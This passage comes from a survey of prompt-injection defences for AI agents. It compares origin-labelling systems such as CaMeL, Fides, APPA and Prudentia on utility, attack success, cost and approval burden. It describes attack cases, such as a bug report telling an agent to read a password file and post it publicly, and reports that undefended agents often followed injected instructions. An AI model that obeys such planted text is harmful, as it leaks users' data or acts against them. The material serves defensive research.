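All 60 AgentDyn tasks require replanning. For example, an agent trying to buy something may find a message on the checkout page telling it to log in first, or may need a code that a website has emailed. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The table shows how many tasks agents completed when they were not under attack, and its last column shows attack success for GPT-4o.

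| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent, which adjusts access to tools during the task | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 0.8% |
| ProtectAI, which discards text that looks like an injection | 0% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

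CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program, which can't include steps that become necessary only after the agent has read a page. Missing rules may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026), a system for testing defences against prompt injection, left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive rules written for each setting.

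Two features of the test made the losses larger or harder to interpret. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, so the user couldn't step in when a task was blocked. They also didn't test Fides, which can replan after revealing hidden text but would then face rules against acting in an untrusted context.

Defenses that don't track origins can also greatly reduce an agent's capability. ProtectAI, one such defense, eliminated nearly all useful work because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injections, completed 55.0% of tasks, although 9.0% of attacks succeeded.

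The models in the table were old when AgentDyn appeared. Li and colleagues chose them because newer models had probably learned to recognise the standard attack text. They report that the defences also performed poorly with GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 models, so better models alone had not solved the problem by early 2026.

### Recovering after a rule blocks an action

An agent can sometimes reach the same goal another way when a rule blocks its first attempt. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, built a system that responds to a forbidden call with a list of permitted ways forward:

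- complete a missing earlier step, such as getting a manager's sign-off
- get approval for this exact call, without loosening the rules for later calls
- run the data through an approved program, for example one that removes personal details
- read the untrusted material in a temporary copy of the conversation, which returns only typed answers and is then deleted

The temporary copy addresses label creep. Suppose a support agent has to read a public bug report before updating a company database. The copy reads the report and returns a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. The report's text never enters the main conversation, so the agent can still update the database if the company has decided to trust answers of this form.

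Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, three models from 2026. In 20 office scenarios of the researchers' own, agents using APPA completed between 88% and 90% of runs, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded. Unprotected agents completed 90% to 92.5% of runs, and between 30% and 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded. Luna's completion rate with APPA fell to 35.0% when the researchers removed the list of ways forward, and to 56.5% when they removed only the temporary copies. No attack succeeded in either case.

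This is encouraging evidence that much of the loss comes from how software handles a blocked action. But the same team wrote both the scenarios and the rules, so the rules fit the tasks unusually well. The team also configured two versions of Fides, which completed fewer than half the runs and let attacks through, but it hadn't given them rules for many of the conditions in the scenarios.

APPA did less well on AgentThreatBench, a test suite by other developers, where it completed 64% to 77% of tasks. On the suite's memory tasks, APPA completed 71 of 150 runs with ordinary prompts, while one version of Fides completed all 150. That version didn't check what passed from memory to the user, and it let 103 of 150 attacks through when the prompts encouraged agents to follow instructions in the data.

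Kravchenko and colleagues skipped AgentDojo because current frontier models resist its standard attacks without any defence. If they are right, researchers can still use the suite to measure how much a defence reduces capability, but can learn little from it about which attacks the defence prevents.

In other tests on 2026 models, the drawbacks varied with the design. PIPES caused no loss of utility with GPT-5.6 Luna, while enforcement in Motwani's memory experiment made every model involve the user more often. None of these comparisons used the most capable models of late 2026.

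### Computing and labelling

Comparing labels takes almost no time. In Fan and colleagues' measurements, 99% of PACT's checks took less than 0.3 milliseconds. The overhead comes from additional calls to language models.

Kolluri and colleagues estimated what an average AgentDojo task cost with GPT-4o, in US cents.

| Setting | Basic planner with labels | Fides | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
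| Slack | 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Travel | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Office | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

Prudentia was four to ten times as expensive as the basic planner with labels. It also took more turns, which makes the user wait longer. With the model o4-mini, a banking task took an average of 2.6 turns with the basic planner, 3.4 with Fides and 7.9 with Prudentia. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs. They suggest training the model on the rules so that the software doesn't have to send long instructions each time.

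Labelling takes people's time. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to existing tools. For each new tool, a developer describes the structure of its output, writes a function that computes the output's labels, and writes or selects a security rule. Developers can save work by relying on descriptions that some tools already carry. For example, the software could always allow a tool described as only reading from a closed system, and always ask a person before running one described as destroying data. These shortcuts are less precise, so they may block more safe actions.

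Designers of systems with several agents also have to choose how to divide work and tools among them. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed different arrangements without running any language models. Dividing work among more agents slowed the spread of restrictive labels, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 20 can form 190. Giving sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the loss of useful work.

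### Fides in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026, Microsoft added Fides as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains Fides using the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker submits a report that ends by telling the agent to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment.

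The developer of such an agent has to label what each tool returns as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or personal. Bug reports are untrusted because anyone can write them, and the password file is private. The developer also has to state what each tool with consequences will accept. In the example, the tool that writes files will not run in an untrusted context, and the tool that posts comments accepts only public material. The software then passes the labels on and checks each call.

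If the model follows the attacker's instruction, it can still read the password file, but reading it makes the context private, so the software blocks the public comment. The developer chooses whether the software stops a call that violates the policy or asks a person to approve it. The approval request shows the tool and the label that caused the block.

Two defaults affect both safety and cost:

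- The software hides untrusted results in variables and has a quarantined model process them. This requires extra model calls, and the planning model works from summaries, but it also saves the planning model from reading long texts. Developers can turn hiding off and rely on the rules alone.
- The software treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label an email tool, the agent keeps working normally, but strangers' emails count as trusted.

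The second default avoids blocking useful work in a partly labelled system, but developers get no visible sign when a label is missing. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would block more actions but expose missing labels. For now, developers can limit label creep only by explicitly removing untrusted text from the context.

Microsoft advises developers not to use Fides when an agent has no privileged tools, because the worst outcome is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". That advice makes sense for preventing theft or data leaks. But an agent that only researches suppliers and reports to its user would have no origin tracking under it, even though a false report that a supplier is bankrupt could lead the user to cancel an order.

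### Approval requests

Every approval request takes a person's time, and people pay less attention as requests accumulate. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people let most of the planted dangerous commands through. A design that sends every doubtful action to a person may therefore score well in tests that assume careful users but protect much less in practice. Kolluri and colleagues assumed careful users when they reported that no attacks succeeded.

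Origin tracking can reduce the number of approval requests by identifying actions that are safe without review. *Flowsh* compares its labelled shell with a permissive sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) that requests a person's approval for every action it can't guarantee is safe. On 17 office tasks, the labelled shell needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

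Flowsh also delays decisions about file changes until a command has finished. It holds the changes in a separate layer and asks a person about them together, so the person can judge real changes instead of predicting what the command will do. Flowsh can't delay decisions about network requests this way, because nobody can recall information once another computer has received it. It blocks a forbidden request before it leaves, and the agent can then ask for permission to try again.

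Prudentia reduces requests to the user through endorsement. If a genuine email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. The planning model chooses endorsement or individual approvals, whichever it predicts will need fewer requests. But a mistaken endorsement does more damage than a mistaken approval. If an attacker has added an eleventh job to the list, a user who endorses the email without noticing has approved that job too.

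A request could also become more useful by showing where the information came from. If an agent asks "Send the report to this address?", adding "This address came from a web page, not from your contacts" could help the user notice a problem. Microsoft proposes highlighting the origin of untrusted data in its dialogs. Kolluri and colleagues expect provenance to help people decide, but leave the design of such dialogs to future work. Neither has tested whether people make better decisions with this information.

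The closest evidence comes from Schlichtkrull's tests, in which agents rejected many more misleading documents when they received an assessment of the source. But that assessment was always correct and explained why the source was unreliable. A bare origin label contains much less information. It would probably help most when the source is plainly wrong for the purpose, as when a web page supplies the boss's address. It would help less with new bank details in a supplier's email, because genuine changes can arrive the same way.
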